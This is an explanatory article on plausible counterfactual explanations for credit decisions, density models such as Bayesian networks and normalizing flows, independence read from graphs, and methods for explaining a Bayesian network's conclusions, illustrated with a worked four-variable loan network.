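# Bayesian networks as transparent density models, and the case for interpretable models over explained black boxes

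## What is a density model, and why would an explanation need one?

A density model is a statistical model that assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every combination of feature values. Features are the recorded facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's age, income and account balance. One of the newer uses of density models is to check whether the explanation of an automated decision describes a person who could plausibly exist.

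A bank's model scores a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and the bank turns her down. She can ask why, and she can also ask what would have had to be different. The bank might reply that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give this example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They add that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people in her position, under certain circumstances, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation.

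The bank's reply is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed version of a case that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved it at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that a counterfactual can do this even if the applicant learns nothing about the model's internals.

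### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow, or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a small neural network that Wachter and colleagues built to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 adjustable weights. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Judging from its documentation, she thinks people could follow it well enough if the company published it. With a complicated but open model, outsiders at least know which variables go in and can probe it, while with a secret one they may not even be able to run a test case.

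An interpretable (or transparent) model is one whose designers have constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin concedes that there is no all-purpose test for this, because what people can follow depends on the field. One of her examples is a lending model that refuses anyone who meets any of a few conditions, such as having at least four bad past trades, or having both a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent trades. A refused applicant can see the actual reason in the model itself.

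A black box's output comes without a reason, so a separate procedure has to produce one afterwards. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it might be a simpler model that imitates the original, a list of the features that counted most, or a counterfactual. Post-hoc explanations vary in fidelity, which is how closely they match what the original model computes. Rudin points out that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that even if their outputs always agreed, the two models might use different features.

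Counterfactuals have an advantage here, since the bank can run the changed case through its model and confirm that the decision flips. But this confirms the result only for that exact case. Günther and colleagues observe that the applicant will naturally also assume that saving $12,000 works as well as saving $10,000, and that being two years older by the time she has saved the money changes nothing. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and the bank's message would include no warning of this.

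### Two kinds of probability

The bank's model is a predictive model, which estimates p(y given x), the probability of an outcome y, such as repayment, for a person with features x. *P²CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) represents such a model as a function f(x) that approximates this probability, together with a threshold that f(x) must reach for a yes.

A density model estimates p(x), which is how common people with features x are, or p(x, y), which is how common such people are together with a given outcome. The two kinds of model fit together by the rule

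p(x, y) = p(y given x) · p(x).

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives p(y given x), so a density model can in principle also make predictions. A predictive model can't be used to recover p(x, y), because it carries no information about which people exist. It will produce a score for any row of numbers, including one that matches nobody.

For features with separate values, such as "owns a home", the model assigns probabilities. For a continuous feature such as income, any exact value has probability zero, so the model instead assigns a density, which is roughly the probability per dollar around that value. Unlike a probability, a density can be larger than 1.

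Since these numbers get very small once there are more than a few features, people usually work with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability or density that a model gives to a data point. A higher value means that the point is more typical under the model. Suppose that 30% of a bank's past applicants are under 25 and 20% of them hold large investments, but only 0.2% are both. Then for the applicants under 25:

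- small investments: probability 0.298, log-likelihood ln(0.298) = −1.21
- large investments: probability 0.002, log-likelihood ln(0.002) = −6.21

The gap of 5.0 in log-likelihood corresponds to a density ratio of 149 to 1. With continuous features, only differences in log-likelihood are meaningful, because measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars shifts every log-likelihood by the same amount. Many papers report the negative log-likelihood, where lower values indicate more typical cases.

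The figures are invented, but de Oliveira and colleagues use the same kind of person, a young applicant with high investments, as their example of a counterfactual to avoid. Neither youth nor high investments is unusual alone, and if the two were independent, 6% of applicants would have both. Only the combination is rare, so checking the features one at a time will never find it.

### Why the nearest case may be nobody

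Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by searching for the changed case x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the actual case, y′ is the score the person wants, d measures the distance between the two cases, and λ is a weight that they raise until f(x′) comes close enough to y′. The formula rewards getting the right score and staying close. How common x′ is does not enter into it.

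In their own experiment, they used the grade-predicting network, whose inputs are a student's earlier grade average, law school entrance exam score and race (coded 0 or 1). They searched for input changes that would make it predict an average first-year grade. With plain squared distance, the search returned students with a race code of 0.3, 0.9 or −1.0. When they forced the race code to be 0 or 1, the search moved grade averages outside the normal range of 0 to 4. One student's went from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6.

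The problem came partly from the distance measure. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so a plain distance counts even an enormous change in grade average as small. When Wachter and colleagues rescaled each feature by its spread, the grade averages came back to between 2.6 and 3.5. This is a good fix, but it treats each feature separately, so it would still allow the 24-year-old with large investments.

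A more basic reason to expect trouble is that the search has the same form as the one that produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *CounterFlow* (2026) explicitly equates the two and notes that the resulting case may be improbable under the true distribution of the data. Wachter and colleagues had seen the problem in images, where the altered picture seems to lie just outside the space of real pictures, and they concluded that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close to the original. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody optimises for it. On this view, a search that optimises one score without checking plausibility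 can return advice that scores well but makes no sense.

Such advice could hurt an applicant in two ways. It may be absurd or insulting, as when an insurer tells a severely disabled applicant to do more sport, an example from Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*. It may also be risky to follow because, as *FACE* points out, classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse. An applicant who manages to become an unusual case may get the loan because of a poor prediction, and then default.

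### Adding a floor

The remedy is to require a minimum density in the search. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, define a plausible counterfactual as the nearest case that receives the wanted decision y′ from the decision model and whose density among cases of that class, p(x′ given y′), is at least a floor δ. The density is measured within the wanted class because the changed applicant should resemble people who repaid, not just applicants in general. In the invented example, with a floor of −4 on the log-likelihood, the search would reject the young investor at −6.21 even if the bank's model approved the loan, and would continue to a case further away.

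The usual choice of floor is strict. Artelt and Hammer set it at the median density of the training data for the wanted class. About half of the real people in that class fall below that floor, so the changed case must be more typical than they are.

Artelt and Hammer compared searches with and without the density floor on five data sets, using two kinds of classifier. The floor raised the median log-density in all ten comparisons, but it also increased the distance from the original case, and the trade-off varied widely. On iris flower measurements with a simple linear classifier, the log-density rose from −34.55 to −0.75 while the distance rose from 1.80 to 4.06, which seems worthwhile. On house prices with a decision tree, the log-density barely rose (−40.49 to −37.84), while the distance went from 0.01 to 14.92. On images of handwritten digits, most counterfactuals found without the floor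 still looked like the original digit, while most found with it looked like the target digit. Artelt and Hammer caution that looking over some samples is no substitute for a proper user study.

Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, ran a similar comparison on credit data. On the German Credit data set, the floor made the counterfactuals more plausible, cutting their average negative log-likelihood from 43.6 to 29.9, while the average distance stayed at 4.4. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance nearly doubled, from 5.9 to 11.0, and the search found a valid answer for only 60% of cases, mostly because it ran out of time. The gains in likelihood may be somewhat overstated, since the same density model set the floor and scored the results. The distances do not have that problem, but the averages for Give Me Some Credit cover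 different sets of cases.

Plausible counterfactuals are not better for every purpose. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people in an abstract setting learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. The nearest point across a model's boundary may be best for someone who wants to know where that boundary runs, even if no real person could match that point. But a person who plans to act on the answer needs a counterfactual that someone could match.

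A density is only part of what the applicant needs, because a suggested change can lead to a typical case and still be impossible, such as becoming ten years younger. There are also other ways to screen out atypical cases. De Oliveira and colleagues use an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that flags a case as an outlier when a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest of the data. An isolation forest is enough for excluding cases, but a density model has further uses, such as adding up how typical each step would be on the way from the actual case to the changed one.

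### What the screen leaves open

Adding a density model requires trusting a second model learned from data, and this one determines which advice an applicant receives. If the training data contain few people like her, it may rate realistic changes as improbable, and the search will drop them without any trace in her explanation.

In *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) chose a normalizing flow, a neural density model, because it can fit complicated data. In *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025) also tried a flow but emphasized Bayesian networks, which display the dependencies between features as a graph that people can read. They argued that this is worth having where fairness is at stake.

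The other question is whether the bank's own model should be a black box at all. Everything above is about how to explain a black box well. Rudin argues that models used for high-stakes decisions should be readable in the first place. The two questions are separate. Němeček and colleagues note that rules on credit already call for interpretable models, and that a person turned down by such a model may still want to know what to change.

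## What does the graph of a Bayesian network show that a neural density model does not?

A Bayesian network is a density model with two parts. The first is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that returns to its start. Each node stands for a variable, and if an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The second part is a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. Multiplying these local distributions gives the probability of a complete case:

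p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ given its parents) · p(x₂ given its parents) · … · p(xₙ given its parents).

This product is the network's factorization. Assuming it is equivalent to assuming that each variable is independent of all its non-descendants given its parents (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*). A variable's descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following the arrows. A reader can therefore work out from the graph which variables the model treats as irrelevant to which others.

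### A loan network with four variables

Suppose a bank describes its past borrowers by four yes/no variables: whether the borrower had a steady job (J), a high income (I) and high debt (H), and whether the loan was repaid (R). It draws three arrows,

J → I → R ← H,

and fills in these invented probabilities:

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job (J) | none | 0.7 |
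| High income (I) | J | 0.8 with a steady job; 0.2 without |
| High debt (H) | none | 0.4 |
| Loan repaid (R) | I and H | 0.95 with high income and low debt; 0.8 with high income and high debt; 0.7 with low income and low debt; 0.3 with low income and high debt |

The network needs 8 numbers. A full table for four yes/no variables would need 15, because there are 16 combinations and their probabilities must add up to 1. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For 20 variables, a full table needs 1,048,575 numbers, while a network in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 160.

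A borrower with a steady job, high income and low debt who repaid has probability 0.7 · 0.8 · 0.6 · 0.95 = 0.319, or a log-likelihood of −1.14. For the same borrower without a steady job, the probability is 0.3 · 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.95 = 0.034 and the log-likelihood is −3.38. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, each variable contributes one term, and the drop of about 2.2 can be split by variable. About 0.8 comes from the job term, because fewer borrowers lack a steady job than have one, and 1.4 from the income term, because high incomes are rare among borrowers without one. The other two terms don't change. If the bank used this network to screen counterfactuals for plausibility, it could see which feature made a suggested case improbable.

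### Reading independence from the arrows

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if p(x, y given z) = p(x given z) · p(y given z) for all their values. In *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling*, Burkart and Király (2018) describe this in terms of prediction, where adding X can't improve a prediction of Y that already uses Z.

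Two arrows that meet at a middle node B can form one of three patterns:

- **Chain** (A → B → C): A and C are generally dependent, but independent given B.
- **Fork** (A ← B → C): the same holds. In an example from Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*, a cloudy X-ray and breathlessness are both effects of lung cancer. Each is evidence for the other until the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer.
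- **Collider** (A → B ← C): A and C are independent, but generally become dependent given B.

Chains and forks imply the same independence, so the direction of an arrow doesn't by itself establish what causes what.

In the loan network, job, income and repayment form a chain. Borrowers with a steady job repay with probability 0.82 and those without one with probability 0.61, so knowing whether a borrower has a steady job helps predict repayment. But among borrowers with high income the probability is 0.89 with or without a steady job, and among those with low income it is 0.54 either way. A reader can see from the arrows, without calculating these figures, that the job becomes irrelevant to repayment once income is known.

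The rule for larger graphs is d-separation. It considers every path between two variables, following arrows in either direction, and a set S of variables whose values the reader already knows. S blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some node on the path is in S and is not a collider there;
- some node on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in S.

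If S blocks every path, the two variables are independent given S.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, show that this rule finds exactly the independences that hold in all distributions that factorize according to the graph. They also give an algorithm that applies the rule without numerical calculation, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

The same algorithm identifies which stored probabilities could affect a given answer. In the loan network, a reader needs only the numbers stored at H and R to find out how repayment depends on income. An auditor who thinks the bank has the wrong figure for the share of steady jobs can ignore that error when checking this relationship.

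A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, the remaining variables give no further information about the node. Knowing the parents blocks the paths that reach the node from above, and knowing the children blocks those that continue below them. But each child is also a collider between the node and the child's other parents, so knowing the child opens a path that is blocked only if those other parents are known too. The blanket of J contains only I. The blanket of H contains R and I, although no arrow joins H to I, so anyone who knows a borrower's income and repayment record can ignore the job when estimating debt.

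All these readings rely on missing arrows. A path of arrows from one variable to another does not guarantee that the two are dependent. Suppose that people with steady jobs also took on more debt. A steady job would then raise the chance of repayment through income and lower it through debt, and the two effects might cancel exactly. Job and repayment would be independent, but the graph would not show it. In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (2013), Meek proved that such coincidences have probability zero if the network's parameters are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Near-cancellations are more of a worry, as Meek acknowledges, because in a limited sample they look much like real independence.

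### Explaining away

Colliders are the least intuitive of the three patterns. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give the example of a man who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. If he then notices small paw prints on the furniture, a cat becomes more likely and a cold less likely, although colds and cats are unrelated. This pattern, in which evidence for one cause of an observed effect lowers the probability of another, is called explaining away. According to *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014), any method for explaining a Bayesian network's conclusions should capture it.

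In the loan network, 40% of borrowers have high debt, whatever their income. The probability of default is 0.243, and the probability of both default and high debt is 0.156, so the probability that a defaulter has high debt is 0.156 / 0.243 = 0.642. If the bank learns that the defaulter had a low income, this probability falls to 0.609, because the low income already partly explains the default. If the income was high, it rises to 0.727.

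The job has a weaker effect along the same route. The probability of high debt rises to 0.667 if the bank learns that the defaulter had a steady job, and falls to 0.615 if it learns that they did not. Once the bank knows the income, learning about the job does not change this probability.

The graph is enough to show that income and debt may become dependent once repayment is known, but the direction depends on the numbers. Henrion and Druzdzel worked out the exact condition. For two causes A and B with no other connection between them, and an observed effect C, explaining away occurs when

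P(C given both) · P(C given neither) < P(C given only A) · P(C given only B).

With low income and high debt as the causes of default, the left side is 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.035 and the right side is 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06, so the condition holds. If each cause alone led to default in only 10% of cases, the right side would be 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, and learning that income is low would make high debt *more* likely. Henrion and Druzdzel give smoke as an example of this reversal. Fire needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, so someone who sees smoke and finds one of them has more reason to expect the other.

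### Amounts instead of yes and no

Banks usually record income and debt as amounts. The standard way to include them is a conditional linear Gaussian network, the kind that Valero-Leal and colleagues used. Each continuous variable Y follows a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of its continuous parents:

Y ~ N(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, σ²).

Each combination of values of the discrete parents has its own coefficients b and variance σ². For example, mean income might be $30,000 plus $1,000 per year of experience for people with steady jobs, and $18,000 plus $300 per year for everyone else. A reader can see how much an additional year adds in each group, and also that the model can't represent earnings that peak in mid-career, because it fits a straight line.

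This form also restricts the graph. Kitson and colleagues note that such networks generally don't allow a continuous variable to be the parent of a discrete one, so with income in dollars, the graph can't include the arrow from I to R. Valero-Leal and colleagues avoid this restriction by giving the outcome no incoming arrows and drawing arrows from it to the features.

Rearranging the loan network in this way requires an arrow between income and debt, because the two are dependent given repayment. They could still be independent among borrowers as a whole, but a reader could no longer tell from the graph.

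### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A normalizing flow takes a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard normal one for each coordinate, and an invertible function f that turns each case x into a point z = f(x). The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|.

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output of f with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Suppose the only feature is income, which is normally distributed with mean $50,000 and standard deviation $20,000. Then f(x) = (x − 50,000) / 20,000, and the density at the mean is 0.399 · 1/20,000, or about 0.00002 per dollar.

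With many features and a flexible f, the determinant is normally expensive to compute. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoid this by building f out of coupling layers. RealNVP is the flow that Valero-Leal and colleagues compared with Bayesian networks. Each layer splits the features into two groups, leaves group A alone and changes group B:

y_A = x_A

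y_B = x_B · exp(s(x_A)) + t(x_A).

The functions s and t are neural networks that produce a scale and a shift for each feature in group B. Undoing the layer is easy because x_A is still there unchanged:

x_B = (y_B − t(x_A)) · exp(−s(x_A)).

Nobody has to invert s or t, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of s.

For example, a borrower might have a standardized income of 1.0 and a standardized debt of 0.5, and the networks might return s = 0.7 and t = −0.4 for that income. The layer leaves the income at 1.0 and changes the debt to 0.5 · e^0.7 − 0.4 = 0.607. Under a standard normal distribution, the log-densities of these two values are −1.42 and −1.10. Adding them to s gives a log-likelihood of −1.82. The flow generates an artificial borrower by running in reverse, from a random z to an x.

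One layer leaves half of the features unchanged, so designers stack several layers and change the grouping each time. The stacked flow still gives exact densities and exact samples, which many other neural density models can't. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts flows with general energy-based models, which are less restricted in form but have a normalizing constant that is intractable to compute.

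"Exact" here refers to the flow's own density for complete cases, and that density may still match the real population poorly. If the bank knows that a borrower's income is high but doesn't know the debt, the loan network gives the probability of repayment as 0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.89. A flow would have to integrate over all possible debts, generally without a shortcut. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024), a review, describes a related problem with probabilistic circuits, which are models designed to make such sums efficient. Adding flow transformations to these circuits without restriction can make the sums intractable again.

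### Looking for an independence inside a flow

Suppose the bank trains a flow on amounts such as income, debt and length of employment, and somebody asks whether length of employment still matters for debt once income is known. In principle the density contains the answer because, as Burkart and Király note, a joint density holds all the information about which variables are independent. But in a flow this information is spread over the weights of all the networks s and t. A flow has no graph in which a missing arrow would show the independence, so somebody has to calculate the answer.

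One method uses derivatives to find conditional independences. If a density is smooth and nowhere zero, variables i and j are independent given *all* the others exactly when the mixed second derivative of the log-density, ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ log p(x), is zero at every x. *Learning non-Gaussian graphical models via Hessian scores and triangular transport* (Baptista, Marzouk and colleagues, 2021) scores each pair of variables by averaging the square of this derivative over the distribution. It estimates the density with a transport map, an invertible function of the same general kind as a flow.

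It is hard to decide which scores to treat as zero. A model fitted to a limited sample will hardly ever produce exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold. For two normally distributed variables, the score is about 0.44 if their correlation is 0.5 and 0.01 if it is 0.1, but a score of 0.01 might also come from estimation error. Baptista and colleagues recovered the correct graph in some cases even when their density estimate was biased, so the method can tolerate some error.

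The score also covers only independence given all the other variables. In a continuous version of the loan network, it would be above zero for income and debt, because the two are dependent given repayment. The collider in the graph shows that they are independent among borrowers as a whole, but the score would not show this unless we first integrated out the other variables.

Flows can also be part of a statistical test. *From Conditional to Unconditional Independence* (2025) transforms X and Y with maps that depend on Z, then tests whether the transformed variables are independent of each other.

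A tester might want a conditional independence test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when X and Y are independent given a continuous Z. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if the test has to meet this limit for every continuous distribution, its chance of detecting any given dependence is also at most 5%, however large the sample. To do better, the tester has to assume something about the distribution, for example that the average of X changes smoothly with Z. If Z takes only a few values, the problem largely disappears, because the tester can run an ordinary independence test for each value.

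This result limits what people can learn about a population from data, so it is as much a problem for Bayesian networks as for flows. When an algorithm leaves out an arrow because of such a test, the omission depends on the test's assumptions. The graph shows which independencies the model assumes. Some may be false, but an expert on lending can see them and object to those that look wrong.

### Any density can be drawn as a graph

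It would be easy to conclude that Bayesian networks are transparent because they have graphs. But by the chain rule of probability, anyone can write *any* joint density as

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · p(x₃ given x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

This is the factorization of a complete DAG, in which every variable has all the earlier ones as parents. It fits every distribution and so rules nothing out. For the loan variables in the order J, I, H, R, the complete DAG has six arrows and needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, the same as the full table. The loan network omits three of the arrows:

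- J to H: job and debt are independent.
- I to H: given the job, income and debt are independent.
- J to R: given income and debt, the job is irrelevant to repayment.

These three assumptions account for the whole reduction from 15 numbers to 8 and for everything a reader can learn from the graph about irrelevance.

Flows have graphs in this sense too. Wehenkel and Louppe (2020), in *You say Normalizing Flows I see Bayesian Networks*, show that a single-layer autoregressive flow, a common type, corresponds to a complete DAG. A single coupling layer corresponds to a sparser graph, in which the features in group A are independent of one another and those in group B are independent of one another given group A. These assumptions are strong and usually false, since they depend on how the designer happened to split the features. Adding layers relaxes them and lets the flow fit more distributions,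 but the independencies visible in the single-layer graph no longer hold.

A designer can also choose the graph first and build a flow around it. In *Graphical Normalizing Flows* (2020), Wehenkel and Louppe did this by letting the transformation of each variable depend only on its parents in a given DAG. They compared this flow with an autoregressive one on four data sets, using the average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better:

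| Data set | Flow with a prescribed graph | Autoregressive flow |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic Circuit (synthetic) | 3.99 | 3.06 |
| 8 Pairs (synthetic) | −9.40 | −11.50 |
| Tree (synthetic) | −6.85 | −6.96 |
| Protein (measurements of single cells) | 6.46 | 7.52 |

On the three synthetic data sets, where the true graph was known, prescribing it improved the fit, though only slightly for Tree. On the protein data, prescribing a published graph of how the proteins affect one another made the fit worse, perhaps because that graph omits dependencies that are present in the measurements. Prescribing a correct graph therefore doesn't have to worsen the fit, but outside synthetic data people rarely know whether their graph is correct.

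A reader can apply d-separation to a graphical flow as to any Bayesian network, but can't read its local distributions, because each is the output of a neural network. To find out how a higher income changes the chance of repayment, the reader would have to enter different incomes and compare the results. In the loan network, the four numbers at R show this directly, and in a conditional linear Gaussian network, a coefficient gives the effect of one amount on another. Even a table becomes unreadable if it gets too large, and a node with ten yes/no parents already needs 1,024 numbers. A transparent density model therefore needs both a graph with many arrows missing and local distributions simple enough for a person to read.

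## How are explanations computed from a Bayesian network, and do people understand them?

A customer or an auditor could ask four kinds of question about the loan network, in which a steady job makes a high income likelier, and income and debt determine the chance of repayment:

- What does the network assume about borrowers? (explaining the model)
- How does learning that someone has no steady job change the probability of default? (explaining the reasoning)
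- This borrower defaulted. Which facts about the borrower best account for it? (explaining the evidence)
- Why did the bank refuse this applicant, and did it know enough to decide? (explaining the decision)

*Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff, 2008) divides explanations into those of the model, the reasoning and the evidence, following a 2002 review by Lacave and Díez. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) added explanations of decisions. Someone who can read a network's arrows and tables already has an explanation of the model. The other three kinds require a calculation, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

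### Accounting for a default

In this literature, "evidence" means the observed values, such as a default. The most probable explanation is the set of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. For a default, there are eight combinations of job, income and debt to compare. The most probable is no steady job, low income and high debt, with probability 0.0672 / 0.243 = 0.277, so this explanation is still probably false. The second most probable combination, at 0.184, also has high debt, but with a steady job and a high income.

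This method also depends on how finely the modeller divides the options. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* gives the example of a man who usually goes hiking on holiday if he is healthy and usually stays at home if he is not. He is alive after his holiday, and the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. But if the modeller replaces "hiking" with 100 equivalent trails, each trail gets a hundredth of hiking's probability, and the most probable explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home.

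The alternative that the paper proposes, Most Relevant Explanation, may leave variables out. It considers every partial set of values x and picks the one with the highest generalized Bayes factor,

P(e given x) / P(e given not x),

where e is the evidence and "not x" covers every case in which at least one of the values in x is different. This is the same as the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of x. For a default in the loan network, the leading candidates and a few simpler ones are:

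| Explanation x | P(default given x) | P(default given not x) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.70 | 0.161 | 4.35 |
| Low income | 0.46 | 0.110 | 4.18 |
| No steady job, low income, high debt | 0.70 | 0.194 | 3.60 |
| High debt | 0.39 | 0.145 | 2.69 |
| No steady job | 0.39 | 0.180 | 2.17 |

The method returns low income and high debt, and drops the job. Adding the job leaves P(default given x) at 0.70, because the job is irrelevant to repayment once income is known. But it moves borrowers with a steady job, low income and high debt into the "not x" group, and their frequent defaults raise P(default given not x). The paper proves that if an explanation already makes the evidence more likely, adding a variable that is independent of the evidence given that explanation always lowers the factor. A method that used only P(default given x) would score both explanations at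 0.70, so it would not favor the shorter one.

A variable can also be relevant and still be left out of the explanation. Among borrowers with low income, high debt raises the probability of default from 0.3 to 0.7, a factor of 2.33. Debt needs a factor above 2.21 to be included alongside low income, so it narrowly qualifies.

A concise explanation can leave out causes that some people want to know about, though. Derks and de Waal apply both methods to the Asia network, a standard teaching example about lung disease. For a patient who is short of breath, the most probable explanation includes smoking and bronchitis, along with apparently irrelevant details such as whether the patient has visited Asia. Most Relevant Explanation returns only bronchitis, with a factor of 6.14, and every alternative in their list is below 2. Bronchitis is probably all that a doctor treating the patient needs to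 know. A patient who wants to avoid another attack would rather know about the smoking, and a borrower might well want to know about the job.

### Causes and explanation trees

Neither method considers the direction of cause and effect. If someone asks why a borrower has a low income, a method that may use any variable in its answer gives default a factor of 2.65 as an explanation. Nielsen and colleagues compare this kind of answer to saying it rains because the grass is wet.

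Later work tried to improve on explanation trees, which present several alternative explanations in one diagram. The algorithm that builds a tree starts with the variable that gives the most information about the other unobserved variables, draws a branch for each of its values, and repeats this within each branch. It stops when a branch becomes too improbable or another variable would add too little information. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is an explanation, and the algorithm ranks these explanations by their probability given the evidence.

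Nielsen and colleagues object that the algorithm chooses variables by how informative they are about one another, when it should consider how informative they are about the thing to be explained. In the loan network, after a default, income is the most informative about the other two variables, job and debt, so the tree branches on income. Among defaulters with low income, job and debt carry no information about each other, so the tree stops there. The algorithm's best explanation is therefore "low income", which leaves out debt.

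Their causal explanation trees instead measure how much the probability of the evidence would change if a variable were *set* to a given value. On the loan network, such a tree also branches on income first, but then adds debt and stops, giving the same answer as Most Relevant Explanation. Default could not appear in a tree explaining low income, because setting the repayment record would not change income. The method works only if the arrows represent causes. Nielsen and colleagues assume a fully directed causal graph with no hidden common causes, and they note that when a graph is learned from data, an expert may need to supply the direction of some arrows.

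### Which explanations people prefer

Researchers had mostly defended these methods with their own intuitions about examples. Pacer and colleagues tested the methods against other people's judgments. They turned two networks into stories about alien diseases or lake ecology, gave participants the probabilities as frequencies out of 1,000, and compared participants' preferences among explanations with the four methods' rankings.

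In one network, a disease depended on a genetic risk and a vaccine. The other had the structure of an electric circuit, in which an effect occurred if A was present, or if B was present with C or D. In the first experiment, 109 participants (after exclusions) wrote down the single best explanation of the effect. In the second, 165 participants rated explanations from a list.

| Method | Written explanations, circuit (correlation) | Written explanations, vaccine (correlation) | Ratings, circuit (maximum 7) | Ratings, vaccine (maximum 3.5) |
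|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Explanation tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |

The rating scores measure how much each method's ranking overlaps with the participants' own. A random ordering without ties would average about 4.85 for the circuit and 2.53 for the vaccine, so the methods did less well than their scores suggest. Explanation trees did little better than chance. Most Relevant Explanation and causal explanation trees did better in all four comparisons, although their correlations for the circuit were weak and fell just short of statistical significance.

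The circuit also revealed a problem with trees in general. When asked for the best explanation, 43% of participants answered B and C together, and 40% answered A. A tree that branches on A first includes A's state in every explanation, so it can't produce B and C alone. The correlations in the table don't reflect this problem because each tree's scoring rule was applied to all candidates. When Pacer and colleagues counted only the explanations that the causal tree would produce, its correlation for the circuit fell from 0.22 to 0.06. Most Relevant Explanation can produce both answers, and in its own paper's version of the circuit their scores are close, at 42.62 and 39.44.

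These experiments tested which explanations people find good, not whether the explanations helped anyone understand a network or make a better decision.

### Reasons that guarantee a decision

Suppose a bank uses the loan network to approve applications when the probability of repayment, given the applicant's job, income and debt, is at least 0.7. Only applicants with low income and high debt fall short, at 0.3. The bank could replace the network with a small diagram: if income is high, approve; if not, approve only if debt is low. The diagram contains no probabilities but gives the same decision as the network in every case.

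Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) produce such diagrams automatically in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Their algorithm branches on one feature at a time and merges any two branches that lead to the same decisions from there on. It then searches the diagram for minimal sets of features that guarantee the decision whatever the values of the others. They call these sets prime-implicant explanations, or more plainly, "sufficient reasons".

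In the loan network, high income is a sufficient reason for approval, and so is low debt. An applicant with both has two separate sufficient reasons. The only sufficient reason for refusal is low income together with high debt. Job status is not part of any of these reasons, so a refused applicant knows that getting a steady job would not help unless it also raised their income.

A sufficient reason describes the classifier exactly, whereas an imitation of a black box may disagree with the original in some cases. But a sufficient reason doesn't show how close the decision was. Applicants with low income and low debt have a repayment probability of exactly 0.7. If the bank raised its cut-off to 0.71, low debt would no longer be enough, and debt would stop affecting decisions.

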